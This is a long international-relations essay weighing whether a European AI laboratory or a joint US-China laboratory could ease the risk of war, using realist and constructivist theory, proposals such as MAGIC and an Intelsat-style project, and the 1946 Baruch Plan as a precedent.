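Allies supply much of what an American AI project needs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists the chip supply chain of the Netherlands and East Asia, researchers from Britain and Canada, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. If the allies kept these from a purely American project and gave them to a joint one, the joint project could become competitive, and the American one would slow relative to China's. The paper uses this to argue for a project led jointly by the United States and its allies. But allies could also use this leverage to restrain Washington, for example by refusing to help unless it kept AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

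Most of this leverage exists without a shared laboratory. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it would remain so if EFAI closed. But a laboratory could help governments hold out longer by giving them a substitute for American models. Washington can answer a refusal by cutting off those models, and a government with no substitute will probably give way first.

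Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) propose a low-cost version of this fallback in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, published by the legal and security website Lawfare. Europe would keep the ability to build a "good enough" frontier model if it lost access to foreign systems, rather than maintaining one. They call this "AI latency", by analogy with countries such as Japan that have no nuclear weapons but have the industry and plutonium to make them fairly quickly.

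A coalition of willing countries would start by funding a permanent laboratory to adapt leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The countries would also share data and computers, train people in every stage of building a model, and practise switching government services from one supplier to another. They would agree in advance what counts as an emergency, such as a sudden export ban, because arguing about the definition during an emergency would waste the time their preparations had saved. Ward-Jackson and McBride compare this agreement to Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which members treat an attack on one as an attack on all.

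AI latency would barely reduce the value of winning a race, because the resulting model would be weaker and would arrive only after a crisis had begun. It is better suited to helping a government refuse demands. It would also probably worry Beijing less than a permanent frontier project, although a crash programme launched during a Taiwan crisis could alarm Chinese planners.

The larger problem is that the United States protects many of these allies. Japan and South Korea depend on it for their defence against China, and European countries depend on it in NATO, so they would take a serious risk by withholding chips or researchers. If they slowed down only the United States, Beijing might also see an opportunity, and the risk of war would fall only if the United States were the more reckless of the two rivals.

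### Offering both rivals a trusted place for testing and verification

If Washington and Beijing agreed to limit the size of the AI systems they train, each would want proof that the other was complying. But neither would let the other's engineers into its data centres, because they could learn far more than whether it was complying. A third party could inspect both and report only whether each was keeping the agreement. This would ease the security dilemma, because neither government would have to guess whether the other was keeping to the limit.

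CFG, the Brussels think tank behind the large "CERN for AI" plan, wants Europe to provide verification. Its *AI Preparedness* argues that the two powers cannot build verification systems for themselves, since neither would trust one the other had made. CFG proposes investing in hardware that can confirm where chips are and what tasks they are running, methods for assessing a system without revealing its design, and records that show if anyone has altered them.

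Demand for such a service may grow because even the developers of AI systems cannot fully explain how those systems reach their outputs. Inspecting a model's internals therefore does not settle disagreements about what it will do. Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that authority moves as a result to whoever tests, audits and certifies the systems. Medical regulators can similarly approve a drug based on trial results without knowing exactly how it works. Tran expects this shift to benefit technically capable countries with ties to both great powers, such as South Korea, Singapore and India.

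This kind of counterweight does not have to keep up in a race. CFG doubts that Europe will build systems that can compete with those of the richest American and Chinese laboratories, and thinks this makes independent expertise more necessary. An inspector who has never worked with a very capable model will struggle to recognise a dangerous one. Still, there must be an agreement to verify, and a European laboratory cannot produce one by itself. CFG also warns that the scheme needs the consent of both the United States and China, and that Europe could appear to take sides if only one of them were inspected.

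### Peace, sovereignty and growth

Most people who want a third AI power want it for reasons other than preventing a war between the United States and China. Abecassis and colleagues argue that the partnership they propose is essential for members' sovereignty, democratic values, economic growth, innovation and national security. They point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and they think a partnership could have real influence without dominating frontier AI. They expect it to stop Washington or Beijing from setting the world's rules alone and to encourage more responsible development elsewhere. Both effects might make conflict less likely. But they also expect it to strengthen members' armed forces, which Jervis would say frightens rivals.

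The French government makes a similar case for EFAI. The Élysée calls AI a foundation for industrial competitiveness, scientific leadership and democratic resilience. In The Logic's *Bengio says Canada can't go it alone*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the Oxford blueprint, argues that Canada must join with other democracies or face domination by the United States, China and their technology giants. These arguments may be right, but making a country more independent does not necessarily make the world more peaceful.

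Two publications from the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, also have other goals. *Making the case for a third AI technology stack* (2025) uses "stack" to mean everything AI requires, from minerals and chips to models and applications. It recommends a third stack, led by Europe, to increase competition and give countries a democratic alternative. It uses the word "counterweight" only in relation to China, and Brookings hopes the United States will join. The 2026 paper is more modest, and proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea focus on AI for places such as hospitals, power grids and railways, where who controls a system matters more than its price. This is meant to give them enough choice and bargaining power to keep dependence from turning into subordination.

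The most ambitious plan is also about sovereignty. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimates that the EU, Canada and Australia would together need about $500 billion over four years to build a real frontier laboratory, with more than half going on some 3 million advanced chips and the data centres to house them. He doubts that governments will do it, but he thinks anything less would be pointless as a route to sovereignty. If Washington restricts access to the best models, a "fast-follower" that stays a few months behind will no longer be able to see what it is supposed to copy. If Washington does not, buying American models is cheaper. He calls the EU's frontier AI initiative, apparently an earlier name for EFAI, a good idea that the Commission had watered down.

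A fast-follower could, however, do more to reduce the risk of war than Leicht's argument suggests. A European laboratory six months behind might not protect Europe from American pressure, but it would limit how long either great power could be the only one with a new capability. That could reduce what either power gains by being first, provided that six months is too short to disarm a rival. But a laboratory that gave Europe full sovereignty could make the rivalry worse if it kept its best systems for NATO's armies.

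Explicit claims about peace are rare, but Capri (2026) makes one in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, written for the Asia Research Institute in Singapore. He warns that faulty or compromised AI could start or widen a war, and says that middle powers must now build the safety institutions that the United States and China will not. He treats CERN as a model for shared funding and common oversight of a dangerous technology. His argument therefore supports a trusted place for testing much more than it supports a third competitor.

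### Whether an ally of the United States can be a counterweight

The obvious objection is that Europe is not neutral. Even Capri concedes that old alliances and distrust of Beijing mean middle powers will have to work with Silicon Valley first. In late June 2026 the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure AI supply chains, after France initially opposed it. In August, Reuters reported on a draft US State Department letter which said that signatories could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with America's. The immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation for cooperation on AI, but Brookings notes that the wording is broad enough to cover projects unrelated to China. Reuters could not establish whether Washington would send the letter.

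Scientific ties are more mixed. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) found that Germany, one of EFAI's founders, has become integrated with American AI research but not with Chinese. Several other European countries have close ties to both and could connect the two.

The objection is most serious for verification. CFG compares Europe to Vienna, which served as neutral ground for Cold War negotiations, but Austria had declared permanent neutrality in 1955. EFAI's founders are all in NATO, including Finland, which gave up decades of military non-alignment to join in 2023. China would have to accept inspectors from an alliance that its main rival leads. Tran's example of South Korea suggests that a formal US ally can still mediate on some questions, but certifying commercial products requires much less trust than inspecting a military programme.

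A laboratory must be independent to make a decisive advantage less likely, but it does not have to be neutral. Europe could be friendly to the United States and still limit the American lead, as long as Washington could not take over the laboratory's models in a crisis. If Washington could, the laboratory would only add to that lead.

That independence would be hard to protect. Brookings expects Washington to respond to a middle-power project with threats over chip licences, cloud contracts or security ties. Some members may not want to resist. Chatham House, a London think tank, points out that siding with one AI superpower can be the most rational choice for a country under acute military threat, and Poland, another of EFAI's founders, borders both Russia and Ukraine.

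Being an ally is an advantage, however, when it comes to withholding help, because only a partner has help to withhold. Beijing might even be reassured that Washington had allies who could refuse, but probably only after seeing them refuse.

Wider membership could reduce the problem. CFG wants its "CERN for AI" to be open from the start to Britain, Switzerland, Canada, Japan and South Korea. Switzerland is the only neutral country on that list, and it hosts the original CERN. Both rivals would be more likely to trust results from a testing centre in Geneva, with its own staff and rules they had both approved, than from one that answers to seven NATO governments.

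## The constructivist case that shared research changes how rivals see each other

Realists take the rivalry between Washington and Beijing as given, whether they fear a shared AI laboratory or welcome one. Constructivists ask where the rivalry comes from. If it depends partly on what each side has learned to believe about the other, the people a laboratory brings together and the way its founders talk about it could matter more than the systems it builds.

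The main constructivist works are about missiles, alliances and pollution, so applying them to AI laboratories is an inference. But recent writers have argued directly that the "AI race" is partly a story people tell.

### Why the same missile can be alarming or harmless

The title of a paper by the American political scientist Alexander Wendt, *Anarchy is what states make of it* (Wendt 1992), became constructivism's best-known slogan. Wendt pointed out that British and Soviet missiles could both have destroyed American cities, but American planners feared only the Soviet ones. American military power likewise means something different to Canada than to Cuba. We therefore cannot tell who will fear whom just from knowing who owns which weapons.

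Many realists would answer that a state has to assume the worst, because one mistake could be fatal. Wendt replies that no society could function if people decided everything that way. People act on what is probable, which they learn from how others behave. He imagines a first meeting with aliens. If they arrived in a thousand spaceships and destroyed New York, we would treat them as enemies. If they arrived in one ship and seemed to say they came in peace, we would stay alert but probably try to reassure them, if only to avoid making an enemy for no reason.

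From then on, when one state acts, the other interprets the act and responds, and both adjust their expectations. After enough rounds, these expectations become hard to change, and a state that others treat as a threat tends to behave like one. In Wendt's view, the lack of any authority above states permits the security dilemma but does not cause it.

In the earlier example of three AI developers, the state raced because it was only 80% confident that each rival would hold back. If contact between scientists raised that confidence to 84%, holding back would be worth about 7.06, just above the 7 from racing, and the state would stop. A defensive realist could accept this, since only the state's information has changed. Wendt argues that interests can change too. If the state came to see its rivals' safety as partly its own, racing might be worth only 6, and the state would hold back even if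 its confidence stayed at 80%.

### Scientists who carry ideas into government

Research could have such effects through expert communities. In the late 1980s the political scientist Peter Haas studied how the countries around the Mediterranean agreed to control its pollution. He found that marine scientists from different countries agreed on what caused the damage, what evidence counted and what policy they wanted. Governments turned to them because ministers did not understand the problem. Algeria at first suspected that pollution rules would hold back its industry, but came to support the rules after these scientists gained influence in its government.

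Emanuel Adler gave a similar account of nuclear arms control. American strategists developed the idea around 1960, and it reached Soviet officials partly through the Pugwash meetings of scientists, before the two governments limited missile defences in 1972.

For this to work in AI, scientists from rival countries have to meet and agree on something important, and their governments have to listen to them. A shared facility could help them meet. Even a bloc facility such as EFAI could invite Chinese and American visitors.

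Agreement is harder to reach. Most people in Silicon Valley and Washington who expect AGI think developers will reach it by giving language models ever more computing power. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the journalist Yi-Ling Lu reports that several leading Chinese scientists instead think AGI will need a body to act in the physical world. They include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Scientists who disagree about what is coming will struggle to give their governments the same warning.

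Access is harder still, because AI scientists work under a suspicion that Haas's scientists did not face. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on a panel in Washington in 2026 with two Chinese scientists and called for cooperation on AI rules, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. The United States has also put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading research institute, on an export blacklist.

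Experts can also bring frightening ideas into government. Lu describes how, after the release of ChatGPT, the belief became popular in Washington that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate permanently. Several people who helped design President Biden's limits on chip sales to China had earlier overlapped at a Washington research centre and in the White House science office. Like Haas's marine scientists, they had access to power and shared beliefs about cause and effect, but their policy was containment.

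### Countries that stop expecting war

In 1957 the political scientist Karl Deutsch and his colleagues called a group of states a "security community" if their people feel sure they will settle their disputes without fighting. Members can keep separate governments, as the United States and Canada do. They still quarrel, sometimes bitterly, but their armies do not prepare to fight each other.

Adler and Michael Barnett later described how such communities grow. States begin to cooperate for ordinary reasons, such as trade or a common enemy. Frequent dealings and joint institutions then give them evidence of how the others behave, and over decades the states may come to think of themselves as a group. A shared laboratory could be one such institution.

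But EFAI's seven members already belong to a security community. German and Polish researchers may get to know each other better at EFAI, but hardly anyone expects a war between Germany and Poland. The United States and China do not share such a community, and neither is a member of EFAI.

Contact alone may not do much to improve relations between rivals. About 370,000 Chinese students were at American universities in the 2019–20 academic year, far more people than any laboratory could employ, yet relations between the two governments were getting worse. A constructivist could reply that students do not build anything together, or that relations would have been even worse without them. The second claim is hard to check, which is a weakness of the theory.

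A security community may also need outsiders. The North Atlantic community that Deutsch studied formed while facing the Soviet Union. If Europeans felt closer to each other because they were jointly resisting American and Chinese technology, the peace among them would come with more suspicion between them and outsiders.

### Rules about what is acceptable

Constructivists also study norms, the shared expectations about what decent or responsible states do. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued that American leaders came to see the use of nuclear weapons as unacceptable, even against countries that had none, such as North Vietnam. Realists suspect that those leaders mainly feared Soviet retaliation or setting a dangerous example. Both explanations may be partly right.

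One such norm is beginning to form for AI. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. They reached this agreement without a shared laboratory, but it did not settle what counts as human control. An officer who approves a target list thirty seconds after a machine compiles it is technically in control, but may not have had time to check it. Researchers at a shared facility could test how much time and information people need to catch a machine's mistakes, and publish the results for every army to read.

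Of these ways to influence rivals, promoting norms probably suits a bloc facility best, because it can publish work on norms without Chinese or American members. It could also set an example by refusing military contracts. Its influence would be modest, though, if its member governments used AI in ways it had called unacceptable.

### Who says there is an AI race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of advanced AI at the University of Cambridge, thinks Americans have largely invented the race with China to build AGI or superintelligence. He and the researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that American companies are racing against each other and using the threat of Chinese AGI to justify it. In April 2026 he, Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim published *When the Chips Are Down*, a paper on technology companies as "power brokers". Lu's article in Transformer draws on the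 same work.

Some of their evidence is about who told the story and what they wanted. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Lu cites, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and that his company needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024 opponents of a California safety-testing bill said it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its AI policy proposals to the Trump administration, including in its case for looser copyright rules.

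This shows that the story has been useful to companies, not that it is false. Stronger evidence is that the meaning of winning keeps changing. Many of Biden's officials thought the winner would be the first country to reach AGI, so they tried to keep advanced chips out of China. David Sacks, as President Trump's AI adviser, said winning meant a world running on American technology, which is a reason to sell chips more widely. Critics writing in Lawfare go further and argue that the race has no finish line, because military AI keeps accumulating and rivals quickly copy what others learn.

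China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, is mostly about using AI throughout the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The government has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a state project to build AGI would probably require. China's chief economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, technologies that made many countries richer without letting any one of them dominate the world. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke add that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close.

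In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) described AGI as a "sociotechnical fiction", an imagined future that attracts money and influences decisions before anyone has built it. He also questioned whether AGI was feasible. That doubt looks weak given how much AI has advanced since then, but his point that expectations direct investment does not depend on it. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, talk of an arms race brings American companies support from their own government and potentially from others that want to compete. EFAI might be an example, since AMD is one of its founding partners.

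### What would count against this argument

Public plans are weak evidence about secret programmes, because a government racing to superintelligence for military reasons might not announce it in a plan for factories and the ageing population. But a large project would be hard to hide because it would need many scarce chips.

Some recent Chinese statements also fit the argument less well. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Lu considers the wording cautious, and notes that the Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose AI", which sounds less dramatic than the English term. Still, AGI now appears in the country's main planning document. Chinese executives are bolder. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, described AGI as a starting point and superintelligence as the ultimate goal. The heads of DeepSeek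 and Zhipu also say they want to build AGI. Their funding does not yet match these ambitions. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from funding rounds and its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

China could also be a serious competitor without aiming at superintelligence. A commentary published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes Chinese developers as "doggedly in pursuit" of American models and expects them to follow closely if an American laboratory reaches superintelligence. The commentary doubts that being first would bring a lasting advantage, so it argues against racing to dominate but does not deny that the two countries are competing. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* similarly argues that the competition is real but that parts of the American story about it need closer examination.

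The evidence so far supports Ó hÉigeartaigh on the narrow claim that the Chinese state has not organised itself to reach superintelligence first. It does not show that Chinese leaders are unconcerned about falling behind. His argument would be much weaker if Beijing brought its scattered computing power under one programme, stopped Chinese companies from releasing their best models, or made superintelligence a national goal with a large budget.

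Even a large Chinese programme might not prove the American story right, because China could have built it in response to that story. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 partly on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Satellite photographs soon showed that there was no such gap and that the Soviets had only a handful of intercontinental missiles. The United States built about 1,000 Minuteman missiles anyway, and by the early 1970s the Soviet Union had more land-based missiles than the Americans did. Historians disagree about how much one build-up caused the other.

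Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race to a decisive advantage in AI a "dangerous fiction" that could fulfil itself, much as Wendt says of realism. There are small signs of this already. The first line of the American AI Action Plan of 2025 declares a race for "global dominance", and a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai said that this made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. Rendall and colleagues report that President Trump has since said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the analyst Paul Triolo argues that the competition has also held back an international framework for AI safety.

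### How the founders of EFAI and CERN described their laboratories

If stories matter this much, European leaders should be careful with the ones they tell. In October 2026, 59 European scientists, entrepreneurs and other leaders asked for "A Strategy to Compete and Win" in the last chapter of their open letter, The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026). Seven weeks later, when Macron spoke in Paris about winning the race, he warned that Europeans had "no other choice" but to accelerate.

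Macron was speaking about Europe's AI effort in general, and the company projects he presented were for things like car design and low-emission aircraft, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Europe could win that kind of race by selling more cars. But a listener in Beijing or Washington already knows the phrase "AI race" from a story in which the winner rules the loser. Constructivists would expect that listener to interpret Macron's words through that story, whatever he meant.

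EFAI's founders chose milder language, such as "technological sovereignty" in the Élysée release. Chinese officials may well see that phrase as defensive. Wendt suggests that a state interprets another's gesture partly by asking what it would have meant by the same gesture, and China presents its own policy of technological self-reliance as protection against foreign pressure.

CERN's founders, too, wanted to stop scientists leaving for America and to build machines that no single European country could afford. But its founding convention of 1953 confined the laboratory to research of "a pure scientific and fundamental character", ruled out work for military requirements and required it to make its results public. Its twelve founding members included neutral Sweden and Switzerland and communist Yugoslavia, so it was hard to mistake for a NATO body.

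The comparison is slightly unfair to EFAI, because CERN's physicists had moved on to questions with few direct military uses, while AI research has many. EFAI therefore needs a written limit more than CERN did. Its members could still put one in the statutes of the legal body that the Commission has yet to approve. They could also stop talking about a race, but this might not impress a realist, because they would give up nothing by doing so.

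### Why realists doubt that friendship lasts

Realists reply that intentions can change faster than capabilities. The next government will inherit the laboratory, the chips and the trained staff, so a cautious state should plan for what a hostile government could do with them.

AI makes this reply stronger in one respect, because Deutsch's communities took decades to form, while AI developers release much better models every few months. American and Chinese scientists might need twenty years to build real trust, and either country might gain a frightening new capability in the second year.

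But intentions do not always change so easily. France and Germany have changed governments many times since the 1950s, and neither has returned to planning for war. Wendt accepts that one aggressive state forces others to defend themselves, but he argues that the damage depends on how much trust they had built beforehand. He expects states that already see their safety as shared to defend each other, and states that distrust each other to struggle to form an alliance at all.

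In 1992 Wendt asked whether NATO's members would start to fear each other again now that the Soviet threat was gone. He thought they would not if they had other reasons to see their safety as shared. Mearsheimer had warned in 1990 that Europe could return to its old rivalries after the Cold War. More than thirty years later, Germany and France have not armed against each other, which supports Wendt's view. The evidence is inconclusive, though, because American troops stayed in Europe and Russia later became a threat again, and either could have kept the allies together for realist reasons.

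A better test would change either a laboratory's power or its relations with others while the other stayed the same.

| What happens | Offensive realists expect | Constructivists expect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EFAI gets ten times as many chips, but its founders' language and its contacts with China stay the same | Beijing becomes more worried | Beijing's view changes little |
| EFAI drops all talk of a race and hosts Chinese scientists for years, with the same number of chips | Beijing's view changes little | Beijing becomes less worried |
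| EFAI catches up with the best American laboratories | Washington starts to plan for Europe as a possible military rival | Washington complains about trade but does not fear an attack |

The second case is harder to interpret because defensive realists also expect reassurance to work when the side offering it takes a risk or gives something up. They would expect Beijing to respond if EFAI let inspectors in or gave up useful military work, but not if ministers only changed their speeches. So the most revealing evidence would be a lasting change in Chinese military planning after Europeans had changed only how they talked about the laboratory and whom they invited to it.

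## The case for a laboratory that includes both the United States and China

Some writers on AI think war becomes more likely because the United States and China each fear that the other will build decisive AI first. A European laboratory such as EFAI would not remove that fear, since it would leave both rivals outside and free to race as before. It could also complicate a deal between them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if only the United States stopped advancing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next developer would probably need only a couple of years to catch up. A well-funded European laboratory could be that developer, so Washington and Beijing would need Europe's agreement too.

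Supporters of a joint facility have written about AI laboratories directly, so their case depends less on inference from general theory. But most supporters mainly want to stop people from losing control of AI, and treat a lower risk of war as a further benefit.

### Goldstein and Salib's proposal

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher in Hong Kong, and Peter Salib, a law professor in Houston, make the most direct argument about war in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025). They start from the premise that coming second in the AI race is dangerous, which gives the losing country a motive for preventive attack. Bargaining models of war describe this problem more formally.

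Nuclear powers have eased similar fears by agreeing to cut their arsenals, but Goldstein and Salib doubt that this would work for AI. A government that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on schools and hospitals, but giving up advanced AI would also mean giving up new medicines, faster science and a great deal of wealth. However, a finished AI model is computer code, so the United States could give China a copy without losing its own, and China would catch up at once.

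Neither government would believe the other's promise to share its AI models, because the other could keep its best model secret and hand over a worse one. Goldstein and Salib therefore want both countries to get their models from the same laboratory, which would have to be the best in the world.

The laboratory would begin as a merger between a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both governments would put their AI investments into it and help it gather more chips than anyone else, though Goldstein and Salib do not say how the governments would split the cost. High pay and the best equipment would attract top researchers from both countries. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into two versions, one for each country's politics and values. The two countries would also split the computing power for running the models roughly equally, because a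 country with 10,000 times fewer chips could run 10,000 times fewer copies.

The United States would lose a lot of computing power under an equal split. Suppose it has 75% of the world's AI computing power and China has 15%, as in the Oxford estimate, and each puts half of its chips into a common pool and gets to use half of the pool. The United States would put in 37.5% of the world's total and China 7.5%, and each would get to use 22.5%. Counting the chips they kept at home, the American lead would shrink from 5:1 to 2:1. The two countries would have equal computing power only if they pooled all their chips.

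For Goldstein and Salib's plan to work, the laboratory would also have to stay ahead of every private company, though they do not ask for a ban on other laboratories. If Google or Alibaba built a better system, one country would again have an advantage and the other would have reason to fear it.

Equal access addresses the fear of being overtaken, but not the temptation to strike first. If the shared model were very good at disabling an enemy's command networks, each side would have a reason to use it before the other did. In Jervis's terms, attacking can be better than waiting even when two states are equally armed.

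### One project instead of many

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes keeping a shared laboratory ahead by banning its competitors by treaty. The United States and China could champion the treaty, with an early promise that every other country could join. Members would order cloud-computing companies to refuse any training run above a set size, and the paper suggests a limit of a million billion billion (10²⁴) arithmetic operations. Members would also track advanced chips and stop exporting them to countries that stayed out of the treaty or broke its rules.

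MAGIC's scientists would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best in 2023, and try to make them provably safe before building anything stronger. If they failed, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The first benefits for members would probably be scientific and medical discoveries. Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether governments would agree to the ban, which has become harder to accept since they wrote. According to Scher and colleagues, DeepSeek used about four times the proposed limit to train R1, a model it released in January 2025. A ban at that level would outlaw work that many companies already do.

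The philosopher William MacAskill has tried to design a single project that Washington might accept, modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which he wrote with Rose Hadshar, argues that satellites are a better comparison than CERN or the atomic bomb because AGI will probably have mainly commercial uses.

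Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a project with nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. Non-members that also stopped would get cheap access to the AI, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would be shut out of AI-related trade.

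MacAskill leaves China out of the founding group because he presumes that Washington would refuse to include it. He also leaves out Taiwan, to make it easier for China to join later. But even if China bought every share on offer, 23% of the total, the United States could still outvote it on most matters. Beijing would probably see the project as an American laboratory that came with an ultimatum. MacAskill concedes that his project is less likely to include China than one led by the United Nations, and that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. His plan gives Beijing less reassurance in order to make American support more likely, so it is a poor way to prevent war unless China joins.

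MacAskill also proposes a global convention to be held when AI is about to start improving itself very quickly. As Forethought describes it, the United States would promise in advance to pause frontier development for one month once an expert panel declared that this point had come. Other countries that verifiably paused, including China, could send delegates to help draft treaties, and the countries might agree to do all further development together. In return, the United States would face less risk of theft or a pre-emptive attack. However, a month is very short, given that negotiators in 1946 spent more than six months on atomic energy alone without reaching an agreement.

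Scher and colleagues propose that a coalition led by the United States and China first ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². The coalition might lift the ban only after years of successful safety research, possibly on the condition that a globally monitored project develops AI cautiously. By then the two countries would have had years of practice in monitoring each other. But they would also have solved the hardest political problem before the laboratory opened, so little of the peace would be due to the laboratory.

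Members could leave such an agreement quickly. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends letting them withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far.

| Proposal | Is China a member from the start? | Other frontier projects | Who controls the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
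| Goldstein and Salib | Yes | Allowed, but must fall behind | Each country has its own version |
| MAGIC | Yes, if it agrees | Banned | The consortium, which shares approved results |
| MacAskill's Intelsat-style project | No, but it may join | Members stop theirs | The founders, with the most votes for the United States |
| Scher and colleagues | Yes | Banned during the halt | Left open |

### The American plan of 1946

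The United States has offered once before to put a revolutionary weapon under international control. In early 1946 it was the only country with atomic bombs, and the new United Nations had just set up a commission to study how to control atomic energy. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, led an American committee that asked a group of advisers for a plan. The most influential adviser was Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb. The group's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) came out in March. Historians usually call it *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Acheson and David Lilienthal, one of the advisers.

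The advisers thought that inspection alone would fail, and that competition over atomic energy was itself a serious danger. They wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own all the world's uranium and thorium mines and carry out every activity that could lead to a bomb. Countries could still run their own power stations. The Authority would also do advanced research. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) explains that this was because the advisers feared that a body that only enforced rules would not recognise new threats. The Authority would have been both a regulator and a shared laboratory, much like MAGIC.

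The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages, and would keep making bombs until the Authority existed. President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch made it much tougher, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) describe in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. He wanted violators to face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, which no country could block with its Security Council veto. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources while the United States revealed nothing comparable, so the United States could have learned where the Soviet uranium was and then abandoned the plan.

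Baruch presented his plan on 14 June. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the opposite. Under his plan, countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of a treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. The Americans would have lost their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviets were building some. Delegates from Australia, Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico backed Baruch at the same meeting, according to a telegram from the American ambassador in Moscow (Smith, 1946, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*).

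The Soviet position softened a little in the autumn. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, describes cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. After a Soviet scientific adviser warned that his country seemed to oppose any kind of verification, Molotov asked Stalin in November to let him propose permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed. But the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, so this would not have reassured Washington much. Baruch also refused to compromise on the veto. Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles* reported that even Britain, Canada and the Netherlands were unhappy with American inflexibility.

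On 30 December the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In a cable home that day, the Australian delegation to the United Nations (1946) listed Gromyko's objections: the control system was not clearly under the Security Council, the veto rules amounted to rewriting the UN Charter, and a ban on atomic weapons should come first. The abstentions mattered more than the ten votes because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

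### Why the negotiations failed

Many historians think Stalin was the main reason the negotiations failed. He had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and did not seem greatly worried by an arms race. Holloway thinks that Stalin's close attention to the negotiations does not mean he wanted an agreement. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up a Soviet bomb, in which case no American draft could have succeeded.

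Others blame Washington. Oppenheimer called Baruch's plan a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement, and the historian Shane Maddock considers it an obvious propaganda ploy. Many American officials also felt no urgency. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviets lacked the industry and uranium to catch up soon. An American government confident of its lead in AI could make the same mistake.

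Domestic politics and confusion did further damage. Truman picked Baruch largely to please Congress and conservatives. Baruch then spent months fighting over the veto. But Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, whatever the Security Council's rules were.

Zaidi and Dafoe think that the plan would probably have failed even without these mistakes. Every way of dividing it into stages gave one side an early advantage. Any inspection thorough enough to rule out a secret Soviet bomb would also have shown the Americans more of the Soviet Union than Stalin could tolerate. The evidence about Stalin is strong, though historians know less about Soviet decisions than American ones. The problems of staging and inspection are more useful than that evidence for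 judging a joint AI laboratory, because they would exist whoever was in power.

Staging might be easier today. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, whereas American models are now only about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Finke. Each country has secrets the other could learn from, so negotiators could ask both to disclose some at every stage. Inspection is probably harder, because private companies lead AI development and AI has no obvious equivalent of a nuclear test. There is also no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful, whereas a country that can reliably retaliate gains little from more bombs.

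### Could a member keep a secret project?

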